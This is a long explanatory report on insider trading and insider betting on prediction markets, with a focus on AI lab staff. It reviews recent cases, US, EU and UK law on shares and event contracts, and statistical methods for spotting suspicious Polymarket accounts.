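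Robinhood employees can know which coins the company is about to offer its customers. A new listing tends to raise a coin's price because it brings in new buyers. The data company Kaiko saw signs that somebody was buying before one set of listings. AMBCrypto's *Robinhood listings spark major Hyperliquid insider trading controversy* reports that the number of open futures positions in several of the coins grew in the hours before each announcement. Funding rates, the regular payments between buyers and sellers of these futures, had started to rise days earlier, which usually happens when buyers outnumber sellers. Kaiko's figures don't identify any trader, so they are not evidence against the two engineers.

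It isn't clear what exposed them or which of Robinhood's controls failed. The choice of exchange suggests a gap. An employer can require employees' brokers to send it copies of their trades, but Hyperliquid has no broker to do this. A lab would have the same problem if an employee learned of a flaw in a coin's cryptography and bet against the coin.

### The KPMG investigation

The KPMG case is less advanced than some headlines suggest. Tupikova's headline of 14 September 2026 said an employee of the accounting firm was reportedly facing charges. But no prosecutor had filed any by 13 September, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Roughly $22,000 of Near-Perfect Earnings Bets on KPMG's Audit Clients* (2026), a machine-written digest of press coverage. On 26 September, InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026) still described the charges as in preparation.

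In August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that prosecutors and the CFTC were investigating a KPMG employee who may have traded before a company announced its earnings. In September, it reported that 19 linked Polymarket accounts had bet on the earnings of 18 companies, including Wells Fargo and Home Depot, all audited by KPMG. The accounts won 41 of 42 bets and made about $22,000. Money moved between them, which suggests that they belonged to one person or group. Nobody has publicly shown that the KPMG employee was behind the accounts, though the two stories have been conflated.

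Anyone with an auditor's access to those companies' figures could have won these bets easily. The best evidence that the accounts had such access is that only their bets on KPMG's clients won more often than the prices implied. According to the digest, the analytics firm Bitquery looked at 15 bets the same accounts made on clients of the other large accounting firms. The average price of 75 cents implied about 11 wins, and the accounts won 11.

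How unlikely their success was depends on whether one counts bets or markets. Suppose that each bet on a KPMG client also had a 75% chance of winning, independently of the rest. The chance of winning at least 41 of 42 bets would then be about 1 in 12,000. But Bitquery counted 21 markets, of which the accounts won 19, and the chance of doing at least that well would be about 1 in 13. The second count may be fairer, because several accounts that bet on the same company's earnings are in effect making one guess. If the true chances were lower than 75%, both results would be more suspicious.

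KPMG says it has zero tolerance for trading on clients' secrets and is strengthening its monitoring. Nobody can say which control failed until someone establishes who placed the bets. Accounting firms already check whether staff own shares in the companies they audit, but a system built to find shareholdings could easily miss a contract on a client's earnings.

### Engineers who traded shares

Prosecutors have also brought charges over trades in ordinary shares. In July 2026, they charged two former Volkswagen engineers with making more than $300,000 by trading stock in the electric-car maker Rivian on confidential information about its joint venture with Volkswagen, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Two Auto Engineers Charged With Insider Trading*. A rule limited to Volkswagen's own shares would not have covered the alleged trades.

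A former engineer at the security company Palo Alto Networks was convicted of securities fraud and sentenced to 18 months. An appeals court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The judge then decided against prison because of the engineer's poor health and family obligations, according to Law360's *Ex-Palo Alto Insider Trader Avoids Prison After 9th Circ. Trip*.

### How the cases compare

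| Case and outcome | Access | Venue | Profit | How it came to light | Control that seems to have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee: dismissal | Undisclosed | Prediction markets, including Polymarket | Undisclosed | Company investigation, for undisclosed reasons | Written policy |
| Google engineer: charges | Internal tool, open to all staff according to Google | Polymarket | About $1.2 million (alleged) | Other traders' suspicions, then a federal investigation | Limits on access |
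| MrBeast editor: fine, ban and dismissal | Work on unreleased videos | Kalshi | Over $5,000, frozen by Kalshi | Kalshi's monitoring | Employer's checks on staff trading |
| Robinhood engineers: charges | Jobs at the brokerage | Hyperliquid | Over $50,000 each (alleged) | Unclear | Unclear, but trades there are hard for an employer to see |
| KPMG employee: investigation | Possibly audit work | Polymarket, if the linked accounts are the employee's | About $22,000 for the linked accounts | Federal inquiry; separate analysis of Polymarket's ledger | Unclear |

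In most of these cases, the suspects seem to have used access that came with their jobs. A former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*, but the case has no reported link to trading. OpenAI is the only employer in the table that may have found the misconduct itself.

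People caught trading on secrets are a poor sample of everyone who does it. The Google engineer and the MrBeast editor both stood out for near-perfect results, which a more careful insider could avoid. For example, an insider could spend $1,000 on 20-cent shares, make a $4,000 profit, and then deliberately lose $300 on each of five other contracts. The account would show one win in six bets and still be $2,500 ahead. We can't tell from the table how many people do this.

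Exchanges also choose which cases to publish. Kalshi said in February that it had opened 200 investigations and that more than a dozen had become active cases. It gave details of two, one of which involved a candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own race and tweeted about it. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other investigations found nothing and how many found insiders whom Kalshi could not prove guilty.

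The table can't show which controls work, either. OpenAI, Google and Beast Industries say their policies forbade this conduct. Those policies may have stopped many other people or none, since people who were stopped would not appear in the news. To find out, one would have to compare insider betting at companies with and without a given rule, and nobody has a reliable count for either group.

Cases in which an insider tipped off someone else are probably missing as well. The Google engineer and the MrBeast editor allegedly placed their own bets, so investigators could connect the trading accounts to the people who had the secrets. If either had told a friend instead, his employer would have had only a record of one more employee opening a file he was allowed to open.

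## What does the law forbid, and what is still disputed?

Insider trading is illegal in the US when the trader deceives someone to whom they owe a duty, usually an employer or a company's shareholders. The law does not require everyone in a market to know the same things, so an analyst who works out from building permits and job adverts that a lab is about to order a huge number of chips may buy the chip maker's shares. Courts have spent more than forty years working out how this rule applies to shares, but have barely begun on event contracts. Jury selection in the first criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market started on 7 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

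### Trading shares in breach of a duty

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 ban deception in connection with buying or selling any security. Neither mentions insider trading, so judges have had to decide when trading without disclosing inside information counts as deception.

Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer, identified takeover targets from documents he handled and bought their shares. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares. A company's staff do owe a duty to its shareholders, so they must disclose what they know or not trade. An Anthropic engineer who sells Anthropic shares while aware of an important unannounced delay therefore breaks the law. The same rule applies to OpenAI's shares today, because private shares are securities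 too.

People who trade another company's shares may owe no duty to its shareholders. The Supreme Court addressed this in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client planned to bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. The Court held that he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using their information for himself. Lawyers call this misappropriation, which means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty owed to its source.

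If a lab employee learns that the lab will double its chip orders and buys the supplier's shares, that is very close to what O'Hagan did, because the secret directly concerns the supplier. The employee owes no duty to the supplier's shareholders but has deceived the lab.

Misappropriation requires deceiving the source of the information, so an employee who told the lab about the trade beforehand would not be guilty of it, although the lab could still dismiss them. An employer's policy can therefore affect whether a trade is illegal.

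Outsiders can also owe a duty. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-2, anyone who has agreed to keep information confidential owes one, and outside evaluators have usually agreed to do so. Anyone who learned the information from a spouse, parent, child or sibling normally owes one too. A man who overhears his wife discussing the chip order can't trade on it. Friends and flatmates owe a duty if they habitually share secrets and expect each other to keep them. A stranger who overhears the call on a train owes no duty and may trade.

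Another SEC rule, 10b5-1, treats a trade as based on inside information if the trader was aware of that information when trading. But trial courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and other western states, have disagreed about whether the SEC must also prove that the trader used the information, according to the law firm Carlton Fields.

The SEC can seek a penalty from the lab itself if the lab knew or recklessly ignored that an employee was likely to trade illegally and took no proper steps to stop it. The maximum penalty is three times the employee's profit or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

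### Tipping and personal benefit

In 1973, a former officer of the insurer Equity Funding told an analyst, Raymond Dirks, that the company was faking its accounts. Dirks investigated and told his clients, who sold their shares before the fraud became public. The Supreme Court cleared him in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983) because the former officer had wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing. It held that insiders who pass on a secret breach their duty only if they benefit personally, and that the person who trades is liable only if they knew, or should have known, about the breach.

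The benefit need not be money. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), an investment banker had given tips to his brother, who shared them with Bassam Salman, a relative by marriage. The Court upheld Salman's conviction, reasoning that giving a relative or friend information to trade on is much like making the trade oneself and giving them the profit.

If a lab employee tells his sister about the chip order so that she can buy the supplier's shares, both break the law. If he discusses it too loudly on a train, he has been careless but probably hasn't tipped anyone. Long chains of tips are harder to prosecute because someone who hears the tip third-hand may not know that an insider gave it away for a personal benefit.

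Under *Dirks*, a researcher who warns a journalist that a model is dangerous, and gains nothing from it, is not tipping, even if the lab's shares fall. The researcher may still be breaching a confidentiality agreement, and whether whistleblower law protects them is a separate question.

### Shadow trading and the Panuwat case

In August 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, another drug company of similar size. Incyte had no part in the deal, but its share price rose when the deal became public. The SEC sued him for shadow trading, and a jury found him liable in April 2024.

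The trial judge ordered him to pay $321,197.40, three times his profit, according to the law firm Freshfields. His profit was therefore about $107,000. The Justice Department did not bring criminal charges.

The SEC had to show that Medivation's secret was important to Incyte's investors. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* explains that the trial court accepted this because the two companies belonged to the same small part of the drug industry. The SEC also had to show that Panuwat owed Medivation a duty not to trade in Incyte, and it relied mainly on Medivation's written policy, which banned staff from using the company's secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company".

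The dispute on appeal is largely about what the policy covered. The policy referred to "another publicly traded company" and then listed collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argues that the list was complete and that Incyte, whose drugs treated different cancers, did not fit any of its categories. The trial judge treated the list as examples. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 11 June 2026, and Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes a divided hearing. One judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch". Another suggested that any evidence that the companies were competitors might be enough to uphold the verdict. Akin Gump thinks Panuwat could win at most a new trial. No decision had been reported by early December.

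Panuwat's reading of the policy would still cover suppliers, so even a complete win for him would do little to help a lab employee who bought shares in the lab's chip maker.

The law is less clear about selling a software company's shares short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Suppose an Anthropic employee had shorted Thomson Reuters just before Anthropic announced its Cowork plug-ins. Thomson Reuters had no part in the product, just as Incyte had no part in the Pfizer deal. The steep fall in its shares afterwards suggests that the secret mattered to its investors. But lawyers could argue at length about whether Anthropic and Thomson Reuters were competitors.

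The appeal could also clarify whether a company's written policy prevails over the general duty not to misuse an employer's secrets when the policy is narrower. One judge repeatedly asked the SEC about this. If the policy prevails, a lab that bans trading only in its own shares might accidentally make shadow trading legal for its staff.

### The rules for event contracts

Event contracts fall under a different law, the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces. The CFTC's Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011 and modelled on Rule 10b-5, bans deception in connection with futures, commodity sales and swaps. Swaps are a broad class of derivatives that may include event contracts.

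Rule 180.1 does not impose the general duty to disclose or abstain that applies to company insiders who trade shares. Commodity markets exist partly so that businesses can trade on what they know about themselves. A farmer with a failing crop, for example, may buy wheat futures without telling anyone about the crop. The CFTC therefore relies on misappropriation, as when an engineer misuses a lab's information by secretly betting on its release date. A lab that bet on its own delay to offset lost revenue would be using its own information and would probably not break Rule 180.1, although it might well break the exchange's rules.

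In February 2026, after Kalshi published its case against the MrBeast editor, the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory warning that trading of this kind could violate Rule 180.1. An advisory creates no new law and doesn't bind a court, but anyone who has bet since then will find it harder to claim they didn't know such trading could be illegal.

The Act also bars federal employees from using nonpublic information from their jobs to trade futures or swaps for personal gain. Lawyers call this the "Eddie Murphy rule", after the 1983 film *Trading Places*, in which two brokers try to profit from a stolen crop report. An official who learned a model's release date in a government briefing could break this rule by betting on the date. A related ban on stealing or misappropriating federal information applies to everyone, including a lab employee who learned confidentially that an agency planned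 to restrict a model.

Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Wire fraud doesn't require a swap, but the stolen information must count as property.

### The trial of Gannon Van Dyke

All these rules appear in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, the Army master sergeant charged over the Venezuela bets. Prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the raid of 3 January 2026 in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He has pleaded not guilty.

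Prosecutors say that on 8 December 2025 Van Dyke signed a nondisclosure agreement covering the mission, and that on 26 December he opened a Polymarket account. From 27 December he allegedly placed about 13 bets, including bets that Maduro would be out of power by the end of January, according to News Made Clear's *US soldier faces trial over alleged $409,881 profit from Maduro raid bets* (2026). Inquisitr gives his stake as $33,934. If every bet won, that stake and the alleged profit imply an average price of about 8 cents a share.

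The Department of Justice alleges that on 6 January he asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email address. Polymarket says it flagged his trading to the authorities.

| Charge | What it concerns | Does it require a swap? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful use of confidential government information | A federal employee's use of secrets for personal gain | Yes | 10 years |
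| Theft of nonpublic government information | Misappropriating a federal agency's information to trade | Yes | 10 years |
| Commodities fraud | Trading in breach of a duty, under Rule 180.1 | Yes | 10 years |
| Wire fraud | Obtaining money or property by deception | No | 20 years |
| Unlawful monetary transaction | Handling the proceeds of a crime | No | 10 years |

Van Dyke's lawyers asked Judge Margaret Garnett to dismiss the case. At a hearing in October, they argued that a swap must be directly connected to an economic outcome, and that betting on Maduro's removal was "gambling, not hedging". Fisher reported that Garnett asked them to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. She later denied the motion but left the jury to decide whether the contracts were swaps. If the jury decides the contracts were not swaps, the first three charges should fail.

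The lawyers also argue that the bets required no secret information, because information about US military activity around Venezuela was already public when they were placed. They do not concede that he placed them. A lab employee could make the same argument about a release date that journalists had already guessed. This defence is stronger if outsiders were making similar bets at similar prices.

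Van Dyke's lawyer also argued that his client kept to his nondisclosure agreements because he never revealed the plan. Garnett has already ruled that the defence can't tell jurors that this excuses insider trading. A person can misuse a secret without revealing it, so an engineer who bets on a launch and tells nobody the date would face the same difficulty.

The trial, which should last about two weeks, may not settle what a swap is. Prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, and a not-guilty verdict alone wouldn't show whether the jurors doubted that the contracts were swaps or that the defendant used secret information. A conviction would probably lead to an appeal, and an appeals court's ruling on the definition would bind other judges in its region. A former prosecutor quoted by the law firm McKool Smith says the definition Garnett gives the jury could influence other cases even before such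 a ruling.

### Is a bet on a model release a swap?

The Act's definition of a swap includes a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Read literally, that covers almost any event, since even a celebrity wedding can increase magazine sales and a football result can increase beer sales. A narrower reading might cover only events that businesses would want to insure against.

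Courts have mostly faced this question in disputes about sports betting. If event contracts on a federally supervised exchange are swaps, the exchange can argue that only the CFTC may regulate them and that state gambling laws don't apply. Kalshi won with that argument in the Third Circuit and lost in the Sixth, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*. In August 2026 it also lost a Nevada case in the Ninth Circuit (Law360, *9th Circ. Rules Against Kalshi In Sports Wager Circuit Split*).

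Trial courts disagree as well. In March 2026, a Michigan judge held that the Polymarket contracts before the court were not swaps (Dechert, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, 2026). The CFTC sued to stop Wisconsin from acting against the exchanges, but the federal court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin denied it a preliminary injunction because it had not shown that it was likely to win. In November, a judge in Manhattan, where prosecutors brought both the Van Dyke and Google cases, ruled that the sports contracts of another company, Novig, were not swaps (Tupikova, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*, 2026).

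Losing these cases doesn't necessarily defeat insider-trading charges. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors told Garnett the contracts were "inherently economic" and would count as swaps even under the Sixth Circuit's test. Removing the president of an oil-producing country plainly affects more businesses than a sports result does.

A model release is probably closer to Maduro's removal than to a touchdown, because the lab begins to earn money from the model and its rivals may lose customers or cut prices. The definition requires only a *potential* consequence, and DeepSeek R1 showed how large one can be, though a defence lawyer could point out that most releases have hardly moved share prices. A contract on whether Sam Altman will keep his job should also qualify, but one on whether he will say a particular word at a launch event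 looks much more like a plain wager.

### The Google engineer's defence

Lawyers for Michele Spagnuolo, the Google engineer, filed a motion to dismiss in September. According to the *Wired* report excerpted by Slashdot, they argue partly, as Van Dyke does, that the contracts were wagers. The government argues that the contracts were swaps.

Prosecutors may find that harder to show than in Van Dyke's case. Sidley notes that Maduro's removal could affect world oil prices, whereas the search rankings seem to affect mainly Google's own revenue. Even that effect may be small. The complaint describes the campaign as valuable to Google, but the contracts paid according to who came first, and Google probably wouldn't earn much more or less if d4vd beat Kendrick Lamar.

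Spagnuolo can also argue that the Commodity Exchange Act doesn't cover his trades, because he lived in Switzerland and allegedly traded on Polymarket's international exchange. US courts presume that a law applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. Congress extended the Act's swap provisions to activities abroad only if they have a "direct and significant" connection with US commerce. In *Prime International Trading v. BP* (2019), a dispute about North Sea oil, the federal appeals court in New York refused to apply the Act to conduct that was mostly foreign.

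Prosecutors in the Google case can point to Google's secrets and Polymarket's New York headquarters as links to the United States. They have no difficulty showing such a link for Van Dyke, who lived in North Carolina. Lawyers at Akin expect the Google case to help clarify how far US agencies can police foreign trading on prediction markets (*Law360's Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*), which matters to any lab with staff in London or Zurich.

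A defendant in an untested kind of prosecution can also argue that he had no fair warning his conduct was a crime. Nobody had faced criminal charges for insider trading on a prediction market when Spagnuolo allegedly placed his bets, between October and December 2025. That November, Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said in a television interview that it was good for people to have an information advantage, according to heise online's *Insider Trading*.

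The government has good replies. Rule 180.1 was 14 years old by then, and in January 2022 the CFTC had fined Polymarket $1.4 million after finding that its event contracts were swaps. At Van Dyke's hearing, Garnett also noted that Polymarket's users must agree not to bet on inside information. Ignorance could still matter at sentencing, because under the provision Spagnuolo allegedly violated, a person who proves he did not know of a CFTC rule can't go to prison for breaking it.

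### When a secret counts as property

If a court decides that a contract is not a swap, wire fraud becomes the main federal charge. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a newspaper's confidential plans for a stock-tips column were its property, so a reporter who leaked them to traders committed fraud.

In 2025, the appeals court in New York made such cases harder to win when it threw out the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain. He worked at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, and bought items that he knew its homepage was about to feature. According to Sidley's summary, the court held that confidential business information is property only if it has economic value to the business, and OpenSea's homepage choices were not central to its business.

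The complaint against Spagnuolo seems to have been written with that ruling in mind. It alleges that Google spends heavily on Year in Search, keeps the results secret, and would lose user engagement and advertising revenue if they came out early.

A lab could probably make a stronger case that a major release date is a commercial asset. Rivals would pay to know the date and could use it to hurry their own launches. The model's price and benchmark scores have similar value. The case is more doubtful for a private argument among researchers about whether a model is safe. Its disclosure might embarrass the lab, but that alone wouldn't show that the information had commercial value.

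In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the same appeals court held that a government agency's confidential plans for regulation were not property. Van Dyke's lawyers have challenged the wire fraud charge too. In Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case*, the lawyer Marc Weinstein discusses whether military plans count as property. The defence also argued that the charge has no identifiable victim to whom Van Dyke could pay restitution. The victim would be easier to identify in a case about a lab's secret, because the lab owns the secret.

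### What changes when a lab lists its shares

The ban on insider trading applies to both private and listed companies, but listed companies have additional disclosure duties. The most important for this subject is Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000. When a listed US company's senior officials or investor-relations staff give inside information to investors or market professionals, the company must also make it public. If the disclosure was intentional, the company must do this at the same time. If it was accidental, the company has until 24 hours after a senior official learns of it or until the next trading day opens in New York, whichever is later.

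Before Anthropic's listing, an executive could have hinted at the next model's release date to a favoured fund manager without breaking Regulation FD. Now such a hint could require a public announcement. Conversations with lawyers, bankers and others who have agreed to keep the information confidential are exempt. This exemption is especially useful to Anthropic because chip makers such as Nvidia and Broadcom own its shares and also need to know how much computing power it will want. The rule doesn't cover ordinary conversations with journalists.

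Directors and senior officers of a listed company must report their trades in its shares, usually within two business days. They may not sell the shares short, and must give the company any profit from buying and selling them within six months, even if they had no inside information. Staff who want to sell regularly can use a 10b5-1 plan, a schedule of trades set in advance, while they have no inside information. Directors and officers must then wait at least 90 days before the first trade, and other staff at least 30 days. The company must publish its insider-trading policy with its annual report, so outsiders will be able to check whether Anthropic's policy covers other companies' shares and event contracts.

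The SEC may also regulate contracts on a company's finances, such as its next quarterly revenue. The law treats some contracts on events that directly affect one company's financial condition as "security-based swaps", and Rule 10b-5 applies to those swaps.

### The EU and the UK

European law is stricter about shares. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, and the UK's version of it, people who know that they have inside information generally may not trade on it, however they got it. In the EU or UK, the stranger on the train can't legally buy the chip maker's shares if he realises that what he heard is inside information. Neither law has a personal-benefit test. Insiders may not disclose inside information except in the normal course of their work, so the engineer who talked too loudly may have broken the law too.

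The regulations also cover information that relates only indirectly to a company, which makes shadow trading easier to prosecute. They apply to shares that trade in Europe, wherever the trader lives. RELX, the other legal publisher whose shares fell after the plug-ins came out, trades in London and Amsterdam. A lab employee in San Francisco who had shorted its shares before the release could therefore have broken British and EU law, even though *Panuwat* was still disputed in the United States.

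Event contracts mostly fall outside these rules, which apply to financial instruments. The EU's list of instruments includes derivatives on shares, interest rates, the weather and official economic statistics. A contract on the release date of an AI model doesn't clearly fit any of these.

Britain has another option, because it treats many such contracts as bets and cheating at gambling is a crime. Prosecutors there don't need to prove that the bet was a swap. In April 2025, the Gambling Commission charged 15 people with cheating over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. An election date is much like a model's release date, since a few people choose it and others learn it before it is announced.

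### Pending rules and bills

In March 2026, the CFTC asked for public comment on possible rules for prediction markets, including how to treat inside information. New rules could specify what exchanges should monitor and remove some doubt about Rule 180.1. They couldn't settle what a swap is, because courts have not had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

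Congress could settle the matter by rewriting the definition, but much of its attention has been on officials. After the Maduro bets, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to bar federal officials from trading event contracts about government action when they have inside information. The bill would not cover a lab's engineers. The Senate banned its own members from trading on prediction markets in April, and a House committee began investigating insider trading on Kalshi and Polymarket in May, as heise online reports. Neither Congress nor the CFTC had resolved the swap question before Garnett left it to the jury.

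### Where the law stands for lab staff

The table applies US law as of early December 2026 and assumes that the information is both secret and important to traders.

| Conduct | Status | Main reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the lab's shares before it announces bad news | Clearly forbidden | Staff owe a duty to shareholders |
| Giving a relative or friend a secret so that they can trade shares on it | Clearly forbidden | A gift of information counts as a personal benefit |
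| Buying a chip supplier's shares before the lab's large order becomes public | Clearly forbidden | *O'Hagan* covers misuse of an employer's secret |
| Selling a software company short before the lab launches a rival product | Probably forbidden | The SEC won *Panuwat* at trial, but the appeal is pending |
| Betting on Bitcoin futures with knowledge of an unpublished flaw | Probably forbidden | Rule 180.1 covers futures, but courts have little experience with such secrets |
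| Betting from the US on the lab's own release date | Probably forbidden | The contract is probably a swap, and the date may be the lab's property |
| Betting on a trivial secret, such as a word in a launch speech | Unsettled | The contract may be a mere wager, and the secret may not be property |
| Betting on the lab's plans from abroad, on an offshore exchange | Unsettled | US law may not reach the trade |

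## How common is insider betting, and can trading data reveal it?

Nobody knows how common insider betting is. Researchers have found thousands of Polymarket accounts with suspiciously good records. Statistical methods can identify accounts worth investigating, but they can't prove that anyone traded on a secret. So far, they have produced no estimate of how common insider betting on AI labs is.

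### Scoring unusual bets

Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet separately for each market it traded in, because someone may have inside information about only one event. The score depends on whether the bet was large compared with other people's bets, large compared with the trader's own usual bets, profitable, close in time to the event, and all on one side. An engineer who normally bets $50 on football but puts $10,000 on a model launch the night before it happens would score high on all five.

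The five do not include the wallet's age, although journalists often look for new wallets. Six new wallets together made about $1.2 million by betting on a US strike on Iran in the hours before it happened on 28 February 2026.

The screen flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. These bets won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above the rate expected by chance. Mitts and Ofir estimated the anomalous profit at about $143 million.

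Those figures are weaker evidence of insider trading than they sound. The screen covered nearly 50,000 wallets, so it flagged more than four markets per wallet on average, and the typical Polymarket trader surely didn't have inside information about four events. The average anomalous profit was only about $680. The win rate is also partly circular, because profitability is one of the five signals the screen uses. In a sample this big, even a small gap can span many standard deviations. If the bets were independent, 60 standard deviations would amount to six or seven percentage points.

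Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million almost certainly a lower bound, since the screen leaves out sales, positions under $500 and traders who deliberately keep their bets small. But the total also includes the winnings of people who were skilful or lucky, so the true figure could instead be lower. They acknowledge that some suspicious bets may have been coincidences or hedges against another position.

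### Separating skill from luck

In a paper posted in April 2026, Gómez-Cram and colleagues tested whether an account chose the right side more often than chance would predict. Their data covered 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* describes their paper in detail.

Suppose an account bet $100 on each of ten events, always at 50 cents a share, and won nine times, for a profit of $800. The researchers keep the events, amounts, prices and times the same but randomly choose which side the account took in each event. They flip all of an account's trades on one event together, because buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" is a single decision. They repeat the random choice 10,000 times. Random choices would do at least as well as this account about 1% of the time. The researchers count an account as skilled if this figure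 is below 5%, as it is here.

By this test, 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners. Some unskilled accounts will pass a 5% test by luck, but the researchers got better evidence by splitting the events into two sets. Of the accounts that looked skilled in one set, 44% also looked skilled in the other, compared with roughly 10% for managers of share funds.

Traders can pass the test without inside information, for example by reading basketball injury reports faster than other bettors or by being good at forecasting the weather. The test also misses anyone who bets on only one event. A coin flip would have picked the winning side half the time, so even a $400,000 win on one event looks like luck. The researchers therefore concentrated on accounts that had traded in at least ten events. They also examined three accounts that made well-timed bets on Maduro's removal, and the test classed all three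 as lucky.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a separate screen to find people who bet once and leave, and it identified 1,950 suspected insiders. It flags an account if the owner opened it in the seven days before an event, traded only on that event, stopped afterwards, traded at least $1,000, and gained at least $1,000. The flagged accounts are about 0.1% of the total. Half of them made less than $2,758, but a few large winners pulled the average up to about $15,000.

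Many innocent people could match that description. A newcomer might join Polymarket during a war or an election, make one good bet and lose interest. A professional might open a new account for each event to stop others from copying their trades. The screen also includes only profitable accounts, so it leaves out every new account that made one large bet and lost.

This screen might well flag the 13 new wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser launch, but they would be too new for the skill test.

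### Long-shot bets

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, looks for large bets on outcomes that market prices suggest are unlikely. It defines a long shot as at least $2,500 bet within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Its *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (April 2026) reports that 14% of 66,425 long shots won. The share was 25% in political markets and 52% in markets on military and defence matters.

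Military planners know things that other traders don't, so insiders are a plausible explanation for the 52%. But long shots can also win because the public was wrong. Many people won long-shot bets on Donald Trump in 2024 without inside information, because the market had underestimated him. A single surprise can also count as many successes. The strike on Iran in February made 18 open contracts pay out, so bets on all 18 would count as 18 successes.

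The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's follow-up study, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026), tried to identify likely insiders by examining 78,496 long-shot bets by 12,355 wallets. It labelled 556 of the wallets "Orcas" because they bet in few markets and on very few topics, and won more than 75% of their long shots. The group says this profile captures most of the worst cases already in the press, along with dozens that nobody had reported.

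According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*, 152 of the Orcas were especially successful in military markets, where they made $8 million and won 97.2% of the time on average. The win rate adds little evidence of insider betting, because the researchers had selected the wallets for winning. Luck could also explain some of the wallets' success, since a wallet that makes a single bet with a 14% chance of winning has a 14% chance of a perfect record. The researchers acknowledge that luck is possible and that some insiders won't fit the profile.

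### Why most flagged traders may be innocent

Even an accurate test flags mostly innocent people if insiders are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 wallets belong to insiders, and a test catches 80% of insiders but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 8 insiders and about 50 of the other 990 wallets, so only about 14% of the flagged wallets will belong to insiders.

If a stricter test wrongly flagged only 0.5% of innocent traders, or about 5 people, most of the traders it flagged would be insiders. In practice, it would probably also miss more insiders.

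Another solution is to test only the markets where insiders are likely to trade. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, calculates that about 11% of Polymarket's larger markets concern military action, regulatory decisions or company announcements. Suppose that 110 of the 1,000 wallets trade in such markets, including all 10 insiders. The original test would then flag 8 insiders and only 5 innocent traders. A lab that checks only contracts about itself automatically gets some of this benefit.

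The 80% and 5% in this example are invented, and nobody can replace them with real figures yet. To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers need many traders they know to be insiders and others they know to be innocent. *ForesightFlow* estimates that there are only 10 to 30 well-documented cases on Polymarket, and few of those have reached a court. We therefore can't tell whether most of the 60 wallets that Unusual Whales flagged over OpenAI events belonged to insiders, or hardly any did.

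### Measuring how early the price moved

A third method ignores individual traders and looks at the price. *ForesightFlow* introduces the Information Leakage Score, which measures how much of a contract's total price change came before the public news:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final price − opening price)

Suppose a "released by 31 December" contract opens at 20 cents and is trading at 60 cents one minute before the lab announces the model. The contract then pays a dollar. The score is (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.5, so half of the price change came before the news. A score of 0 means the price just before the news was the same as at the opening, and a negative score means it had moved away from the final payout.

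A high score can result from either a leak or good guesswork. If journalists had worked out the launch week from public clues, the price would have risen just as early. The score can also be misleading when the opening price is close to a dollar. One contract opened at 94 cents and scored 0.93 after rising only 5.6 cents before the news.

*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) calculates the score for a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April. The contract opened at 25 cents, stood at 33.5 cents just before reports of a US operation there, and eventually paid a dollar. The price therefore made 8.5 cents of its 75-cent rise before the news, which gives a score of about 0.11. That is weak evidence of a leak, especially since the price had been falling over the previous 24 hours. The score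 also depends heavily on when the price is measured. An hour before the contract officially settled, the score was −0.33, because traders had by then decided that the operation didn't count.

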